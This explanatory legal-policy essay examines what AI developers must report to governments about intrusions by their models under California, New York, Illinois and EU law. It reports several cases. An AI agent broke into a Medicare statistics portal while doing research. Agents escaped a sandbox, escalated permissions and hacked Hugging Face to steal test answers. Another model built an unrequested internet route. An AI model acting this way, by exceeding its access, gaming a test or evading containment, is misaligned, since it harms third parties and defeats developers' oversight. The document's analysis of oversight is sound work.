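# What AI developers must report and attest to governments about intrusions by their models

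## The intrusions of 2026 and how governments learned of them

In 2026 at least two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, found that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, which neither company had intended. One of the computers belonged to the Australian government, which learned of the June intrusion in September through an email from OpenAI. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

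OpenAI sent that email by choice. On 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, and both said they would welcome a law, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Governments now have to decide which events such a law should require a company to report, how fast, and whether the company must also sign an assurance that nothing else has happened.

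### How an agent gets into a system nobody told it to enter

Under these duties, an AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and controls its use in training, testing and internal work. The duties mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A model by itself only produces output such as text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and leaves it to carry out a task over many steps. The model writes an action, ordinary software performs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. Usually no person approves the individual steps.

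In that loop, the model treats a refusal like any other result. If a website refuses a request, the model may next try another route to the same information, and nothing in the loop distinguishes routes the site's owner permits from routes the owner doesn't. An intrusion of this kind can therefore happen without anyone ordering a break-in or intending harm. It is more likely when the model is persistent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a report on its agents' July intrusion at Hugging Face, found that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that may have been impossible and a lot of time and computation to work on it.

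Developers add extra protection to the products the public uses by running classifiers, separate programs that review what the model is doing and block dangerous activity. They switch these off in some tests, because if a classifier blocks a serious cyberattack, the company learns little about whether the model could have carried it out. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI disabled the safeguards in its own hacking tests to see how far the models could go. Such tests rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain whatever the model does.

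That argument is reasonable for tests of hacking ability, but it does not cover the Australian case. In that case, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model on research questions like those a user might ask about published statistics. The model lacked the full safeguards of a released product, and it could reach live websites because its task was to look things up. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had to escape from a sandbox first.

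### Reports, attestations and disclosures

Coverage of these cases often confuses three kinds of statement. An incident report notifies an authority that a particular event has happened. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true over a stated period, for instance that a company searched its records from January to June and found no intrusions. An intrusion here means an agent's access to a system or data without the owner's permission, whether or not any person intended it. A public disclosure is addressed to everyone, and if no law requires it, the company chooses its timing and wording.

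OpenAI's email to the Australian government was a voluntary incident report. Its web post of 28 September (29 September in Australia), *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), was a public disclosure. The closest thing to an attestation came from Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, at the October hearing. Asked about Australian government systems, he answered, "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked," as quoted by the computing magazine Information Age. This fell well short of an attestation because, as quoted, Orr did not say which records Anthropic had searched or what period they covered, and nobody signed the answer.

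The distinction matters because each kind of statement serves a different purpose. A government that receives a report learns of one event but not how many others there are. An attestation covers the others, but it is only as reliable as the search for them. A public disclosure may reach people whom neither document would, including other potential victims, but it may also come too soon for a victim that has not yet repaired its systems.

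### The Medicare portal, June to September

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare, also operated an ageing statistics portal. Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures, and it holds no individual patient files. In June OpenAI asked its experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figures. According to a company statement reproduced at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model then gained non-public access to the portal, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

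On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which are the best record of what followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* presents them in chronological order, in Australian Eastern time. The date of the September meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia's reporting.

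| Date (Australia) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, and does not mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
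| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

Many outlets date the intrusion to 18 June, including The Straits Times in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), which otherwise gives the same sequence of events in its account of the October hearing. The intrusion happened early in the morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Counting from an American date to an Australian one therefore adds a day. In a single time zone, 54 days passed between the intrusion and the date by which OpenAI knew of it.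 Another 29 passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia, and 5 more before the news reached the Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The records show only that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, so it may have known somewhat earlier, which would shorten the 54 days and lengthen the 29.

A reporting deadline could not have shortened the 54-day delay. Such deadlines usually run from awareness, the point at which a developer counts as knowing of an event, and OpenAI became aware only through a retrospective review of its agents' past activity. It might have found out sooner if it had been required to monitor its agents as they ran or to attest at fixed intervals, since a developer cannot honestly sign an attestation without a search. The gain from attestation could be small, though. If developers had to attest for each quarter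 within 30 days of its end, OpenAI would have had to finish searching its June records by 30 July, which would have saved 13 days if the search caught the case. Live monitoring could have saved nearly all 54 days.

Incident-reporting laws are meant to prevent delays like this one of 29 days. A limit of three days from awareness would have required notice by 15 August, and a limit of fifteen days by 27 August, still before Marles met Altman. OpenAI said it waited because it was "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave the inquiry much the same reason, but then said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

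He was right to, because the extra month does not seem to have made the notice accurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Less than three weeks later, the company listed credentials in its public statement among the things the model had retrieved. In between, officials repeated the first version in a briefing for the minister. The two texts may use "credentials" to mean different things, but on their face, the first notice was wrong about something a defender would want to act on the same day. Services Australia would have been better off with a rough early warning followed by corrections.

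Kwon told the inquiry that Altman did not know of the breach at the time of the 1 September meeting, although others in the company did. If a law's reporting period begins when a company becomes aware of a breach, the law therefore has to specify whose awareness counts. If only senior executives' knowledge counts, a company gains time by being slow to tell them. Counting any engineer's knowledge would start the reporting period for many false alarms.

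The government was responsible for most of the last 5 days of delay. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they opened it about 35 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. A weekend followed. Part of the problem was that OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability", the term for a flaw that somebody might exploit, so the agency's staff set about confirming that the flaw was real and rated its impact as low. The more urgent news was that an AI agent had already exploited it. A rule that gives developers one designated recipient, with staff on duty to read reports, would remove most of this delay, but it would bind the government as much as the developer. The AI Safety Institute found out four days after the Signals Directorate did. On 19 September a ministerial adviser texted to ask whether the agency had brought in the institute, and the agency's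 security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that it had not.

On 18 September McDonald wrote to the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. OpenAI's silence therefore doesn't fully explain the two weeks between the email and Albanese's announcement. The government had its report, and at least some officials preferred to delay disclosure.

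### How many Australian sites

Published counts of the affected Australian sites range from one to five, but only four sites have been named. On 24 September, the government first described one unauthorised entry, at the Medicare portal, and contact with three other sites, contact that Marles called "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI named the same four bodies in its statement. By the October hearing, Information Age was reporting "at least five" federal and state websites, without naming a fifth, while Reuters, covering the same hearing, counted only Medicare and three others.

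Most of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an intrusion. Marles's phrase fits the material that OpenAI's agents took from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which appears to have been public. It fits the other two sites less well. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a public mapping tool returned internal configuration data and logs to the agent. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved configuration data and aggregate survey figures, and OpenAI conceded that it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible. A law covering only plain unauthorised entry would have produced one Australian report, rising to three if it also covered doubtful access to non-public material.

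A fourth would follow if the law also covered near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents also tried to get past access controls and failed. According to the chronology in Information Age, the agent that entered the Medicare portal had just failed in an attempt of this kind. That is a good argument for treating failed attempts as a warning, at least where someone is watching in real time, though a written report filed a fortnight later would have come too late to prevent the intrusion. The government's own review of the incident recommended exploring protections for those who report near misses as well as incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the plans that ministers announced on 10 November.

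### Hugging Face, July

OpenAI's review of its old records, which turned up the Medicare entry, began because of another intrusion that the victim had detected itself. The victim was Hugging Face, a company whose public platform hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, it disclosed that it had detected a significant breach and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and that they ran on two of its models, one of them unreleased.

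The intrusion took place during an internal evaluation of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had switched off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity and relied on a sandbox without internet access to contain the agents. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without any express human instruction. According to the July account, they broke in to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that no American state law obliged OpenAI to report any of this, even the break-in at another company.

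In its fuller report of 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed, as Metz and Stone reported. That was 51 days before Hugging Face went public and more than three weeks before the Medicare entry. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". A duty to report all failures of containment, even those without a victim, would have covered the May event. It is much less certain that such a duty would have prevented the Medicare entry. The Medicare agent was doing statistical research under a different set-up, and a regulator that had received a report about hacking tests might not have thought to ask about that.

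Governments also cannot count on other organisations to be as vigilant as Hugging Face. Services Australia did not notice an agent running commands on its portal, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI has also not always volunteered what it knew. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site. According to Nolan (2026), the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees acknowledged to Reuters that they had known for weeks.

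## What California, New York and Illinois require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents, but only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and broke into Hugging Face. That law probably did not require a report of the Medicare intrusion, and lawyers can argue either way about Hugging Face. Both conclusions follow from how the law defines a critical safety incident, the event that triggers the duty to report. All three states use the same definition.

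California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models in 2024 and then convened a working group to draft a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). A March 2026 amendment finalized the act and aligned some key definitions with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, law-firm alert, 2026). Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly).

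### Who must report, to whom and by when

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. This total includes any later training on top of an existing model. An experimental variant of a very large model therefore counts, even if the variant took little computation to make. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

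In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reporting duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No date in the reporting section; other duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
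| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
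| First anonymised public summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The reporting section of Illinois's SB 315 has no start date of its own. The law requires developers to file an ownership statement from 2027 and to publish a safety framework from 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, appears to place reporting among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028.

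The starting point of each deadline matters nearly as much as its length. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not define discovery. A company like OpenAI, which spent weeks validating the facts of the Medicare intrusion, could argue that it had not discovered the incident until it finished. Illinois leaves less room for that argument because the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. New York's act lists two starting points, that same reasonable belief or the developer's own determination that an incident occurred. The act does not specify which applies, though a regulator would presumably count from whichever came first. None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, the question raised when Altman met Marles without knowing about the breach.

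Even the Illinois wording has a weakness, because the developer must reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened, which is partly a legal conclusion. Engineers may know within an hour that an agent has broken into a third party's server, but the company's lawyers may take weeks to decide whether the event meets the definition.

The report can be very short. The three states' reporting forms have the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name the victim, list what the agent took, or notify the victim. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without telling an agency like Services Australia about an intrusion.

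Reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws. California and Illinois may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", a broader term that the act does not define and that might include foreign agencies.

The penalties are modest. California's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

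### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The shared definition covers four kinds of event:

- access to, alteration of or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) without authorisation, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
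- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer, under several further conditions.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

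Under these thresholds, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in California and nobody was hurt, the theft would not meet the part of the definition covering weights. Arnold and Llerena call the bar exceptionally high for a basic reporting requirement that places little burden on developers, and point out that governments would presumably want such information before mass harm occurs.

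If an agent breaks into a computer system, injures nobody and does limited damage, the intrusion can be reportable only under the deception category. That category applies only if a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

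### Hugging Face under the deception category

Arnold and Llerena examined the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 and found uncertainty over each condition they tested. They treat the models involved as frontier models, which seems a safe assumption.

The agents plainly subverted OpenAI's controls. According to KQED's summary of the company's account, they found and exploited an unknown flaw in the internal service that fetched software for them. They then gave themselves wider permissions and moved from computer to computer across the company's research network until they found one connected to the internet.

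It is much less clear whether they did this by deception. SB 53 does not define deceptive techniques, and exploiting a software flaw is not deceptive in the everyday sense. Arnold and Llerena find the best evidence of deception in the agents' attempt to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But they acknowledge that the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they did.

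The stolen answers raise another difficulty, because the deception must be meant to get around controls or monitoring, and the agents had already escaped before they could steal any answers. A regulator could respond that a test of dangerous capabilities is itself a form of monitoring, which a model undermines by submitting answers it did not work out. The agents also used stolen credentials, and logging in with someone else's credentials is a way of pretending to be that person. But KQED describes them using those credentials against Hugging Face, and the statute requires deception against the developer.

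The statute's exception for evaluations covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that it arguably falls outside the exception. Their reading is better than that of KQED's article, which treats the exception as covering the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

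KQED also describes an experiment at Anthropic that comes much closer to what the exception covers. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet that the researcher had not requested. The exception would cover the escape if the model used deception to achieve it. It is harder to say whether the exception would cover the internet route, because the researcher had set up a test of escape and the model went further than the test required.

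Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. The intrusion caused limited financial loss and no injury, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, so the condition would exclude almost nothing if that were enough to satisfy it.

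### The best argument that SB 53 covered it

The argument for coverage is that the deception category concerns risk rather than harm. A separate category already covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the deception category would add little if it also required large losses. It must therefore cover events that reveal a danger before those losses occur. On this view, the small amount of damage at Hugging Face is irrelevant to whether the category applies.

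Two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk closely match the facts. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The agents also evaded their developer's control. Before July, people had only forecast that a model might do both during a routine test. There is now a documented case, which is surely evidence that the risk was higher than people had assumed.

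SB 53 supports this reading because it directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. One purpose the California Legislature listed is to warn the authorities promptly when frontier models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. The Legislature named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers, and a break-in by escaped agents closely matches that description.

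This argument deals fairly well with catastrophic risk but not with deception. Even a court that reads the statute generously can't ignore the word "deceptive", which must exclude some conduct. The case for a mandatory report would be strong if the full logs showed the agents disguising their traffic or covering their tracks inside OpenAI's network, but weak if they showed that the agents broke out openly while nobody was watching. The duty to report would then depend on details that only the developer has. Arnold and Llerena object that this is circular, since the purpose of a report is to provide those details.

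The form also discourages companies from filing in doubtful cases, because they must explain why the incident qualifies. A company that files out of caution has to state in writing that its model deceived it and showed an increased risk of catastrophe. It cannot notify the state and leave the classification open.

The practical loss to Hugging Face was small, because it and OpenAI both went public in July. But nobody outside OpenAI knew of the escape that one of its teams noticed in May. That escape may have been just as reportable as the July one, because the deception category does not require a victim.

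### The Medicare intrusion under the same definition

The Medicare case fits the definition worse than the Hugging Face case, even though the victim was a government agency.

| Condition | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Holds | Probable, but depends on the computation used in training |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Uncertain | Fails on the published facts |
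| Purpose of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring | Subversion holds; link to deception uncertain | Probably fails |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably holds | Holds |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain, and the hardest to show | Doubtful |

The difficulty is that the access controls the agent got past belonged to Services Australia, not OpenAI. The agent already had web access, so it did not need to break out of anything OpenAI had built. If it tricked the portal into treating it as an authorised user, it deceived the Australian government, but the statute counts only deception of the developer.

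To bring the case within SB 53, a lawyer would have to argue that OpenAI's controls included an instruction or training to respect other people's access restrictions, and that the model used deception to get around that control. OpenAI's published account offers little support for the claim of deception. Evidence that the model hid its actions when it reported back to OpenAI would change this assessment.

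The exception for evaluations does not apply here, because the question about spending on skin medicines was not designed to provoke a break-in. Catastrophic risk is doubtful. The agent carried out something like a cyberattack without human oversight, but its target was an old portal of aggregate figures, and entering it may have taken no unusual skill. However, the agent did this during ordinary research, without being told to hack anything, which some would find more worrying than an escape during a hacking test. The statute has no separate category for a worrying propensity, so this concern would have to fit within the phrase about increased risk.

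California's 15-day deadline therefore probably never started for the Medicare case. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because New York defines covered events the same way.

### Models that stay inside the company

The reporting duty covers unreleased models as well as released ones. All three laws define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, and the reporting form has a separate field for internal use. Developers must publish transparency reports, however, only when they deploy a model, and giving a model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases involved some unreleased models, for which no transparency report was yet due.

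Two other duties apply before release. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the catastrophic risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can set that other schedule itself, but in New York the state's office must agree to it.

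The word "any" creates the incentive that Arnold and Llerena warn about. If a duty applies only to assessments that a company has carried out, and the law sets no minimum for them, the company can reduce its exposure by assessing less. A company that skips an assessment promised in its published framework breaks the law, which limits this somewhat, but the company writes the framework itself.

None of the laws defines internal use, so it is also unclear whether the term covers training and evaluation. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, so a developer could argue that a model in training is under development and that only employees' everyday work with the model is use.

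New York's RAISE Act adds a geographical limit, applying only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If OpenAI trained and tested a model entirely elsewhere, the act might not cover that model before its release.

California and Illinois may find it hard to share developers' summaries of internal-use risk. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 expressly allow officials to pass on incident reports, but they contain no similar permission for the summaries, which only staff who need to know may see. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, since the federal government would be the main actor if a summary revealed a threat to national security. New York allows its office to share both incident reports and summaries.

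### False and misleading statements

All three laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. They also forbid large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The laws exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

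These rules apply to statements to anyone, including the press, and could make it riskier to give a government a false formal assurance. But they cover only certain subjects, including catastrophic risk. OpenAI's email of 10 September, which reported no evidence of access to credentials, appears to have been wrong. A court would probably not treat it as a statement about catastrophic risk, because it concerned one breach of a statistics portal. OpenAI could also argue that it acted in good faith. Dave Orr said that Anthropic had looked for intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. Even if that assurance proved false, a court would still have to decide whether the rules covered its subject.

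The rules on frameworks may also cover incidents that developers don't have to report. A framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages risks from internal use. If a large developer ran a test without the containment it had promised in its framework, then claimed to have followed the framework, both the failure and the claim could violate the law. In California, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives the state an indirect way to punish poor containment, but only if the Attorney General finds out about the failure.

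A developer that tells nobody about an intrusion is harder to penalize, because it has made no false statement and has broken a reporting duty only if the intrusion is a critical safety incident.

### Filings and proposed amendments

The public has no easy way to find out whether OpenAI filed a report in California, so a lack of public information about filings is not evidence that none were made. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face, KQED reported, but this leaves open whether it used the state's portal. The portal's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites confidential submissions. Cal OES's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated.

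Members of the public can also report incidents to California, although Cal OES has to review only reports from developers. SB 53 protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that their company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who had known about the Medicare intrusion in August might have met neither condition, and the act does not list foreign governments among the protected recipients.

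State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he thought the law was still strong but that his work on it was not finished. The most notable proposal to amend it came from OpenAI, which, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, had fought the law. In an August LinkedIn post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, to detect behaviour that might get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

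That wording would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare one, because it drops the requirements of deception and catastrophic risk. When Constantin reported the proposal on 24 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion, but the company did not tell Australia for another two weeks. Whoever drafted the post may not have known about the intrusion. The quoted proposal would require monitoring, but no one would have to report the findings unless California also made a matching change to its definition of a critical safety incident. The post also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout model development, specifically to stop models from getting round a developer's internal controls.

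The review process in SB 53 may not produce that change. By January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES can make rules that accept equivalent federal reporting in place of its own, but the act gives it no general power to widen what developers report, so widening it would take a new statute. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

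New York can do more without new legislation. Its new office may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The act's examples include further information after a critical safety incident, so a developer could object that a rule on lesser intrusions goes beyond what the legislators intended. But the act introduces its examples with "including but not limited to", so the office could try such a rule once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

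## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has required some AI developers to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, five months before California's law took effect. OpenAI has used the procedure at least once. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that OpenAI had notified it of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

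The EU definition of a serious incident requires harm, but not deception or a catastrophic risk. It therefore covers some events that the American state laws miss, but it may not cover an intrusion that does little damage. Lawyers dispute whether the act applies to a model that its developer is still testing, and many of the 2026 intrusions happened during testing.

### The duty to track, document and report

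The duty falls on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes systemic risk as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states.

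*Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires these providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty to keep track of incidents could matter as much as the duty to report them, because a company can hardly track what its agents do without monitoring them. But the act does not specify how thoroughly a company must look for incidents.

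Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
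- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough for a serious incident under the act, whereas catastrophic risk in the state laws involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harms that occur several steps after the model's action. Near misses do not count because the harm must have occurred. The list does not mention unauthorised access to a computer, so an intrusion counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The act does not define "serious".

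### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets no number of days. The deadlines come from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025 and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as operational guidance on complying with the act. As published, the code gives developers who sign it these limits for a first report:

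| What the model's involvement led to | Days after the developer becomes aware of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights, by a person or by the model itself | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

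Developers must report a cyberattack sooner than a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and the authorities can respond to it. A developer must report once it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, even without proof. This leaves less room for weeks of validation than California's rule, which does not define "discovery". The code allows delay in exceptional circumstances.

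The first report must give, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
- the harm and the victim or affected group;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material available on the model's part in the incident;
- what the developer has done or intends to do in response;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

This is much more than the date and short plain statement on the American forms. A regulator would learn who the victim was, but the code does not commit the developer to tell the victim.

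While the incident is unresolved, the developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, correcting the first report and adding anything else it has learned. It must send a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. By then it must also have analysed the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and described related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A developer therefore has to mention near misses only if they relate to an incident that is already reportable. It must keep each record for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the record, whichever is later.

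This sequence would suit a case like the Medicare intrusion, where OpenAI's first notice appears to have been wrong about credentials. The company could have sent what it knew within five days and corrected it four weeks later.

### What signing the code changes

The Commission's August 2025 list of the code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. In April 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier again said that Anthropic had committed to the code, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

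The duty to report binds Meta as much as OpenAI if both provide models with systemic risk, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. Signing gives a company an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. A company that has not signed must show that it complies by other adequate means, so it could argue that taking twenty days to report was "without undue delay" in a particular case. Article 55 grants a stronger benefit, a presumption of conformity, only to companies that follow a harmonised European standard.

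A signatory that misses the five-day deadline does not automatically break the law, because the Commission would still have to show undue delay under Article 55. But the company would find it awkward to defend taking longer than it had agreed to. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### An intrusion that exposes only statistics

Suppose a health ministry in an EU country had run the Medicare portal, and an agent had broken in and copied only non-sensitive aggregate figures. Under Article 3(49) alone, the developer would probably have nothing to report. Nobody would have died or fallen ill. Even if an old statistics portal counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption would not have been irreversible, because staff could have restored the portal if they had taken it offline. Copying the figures would probably not infringe the data-protection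 rules, the most likely route to the fundamental-rights harm, because aggregate figures don't identify anyone. A few extra files on the server would not be serious harm to property.

The answer could change if the agent took more than statistics. If it opened patients' files using credentials like those OpenAI's model retrieved from the real portal, the incident could well infringe fundamental-rights obligations. A developer would therefore have to investigate before ruling out a report, and the authorities would depend on that investigation.

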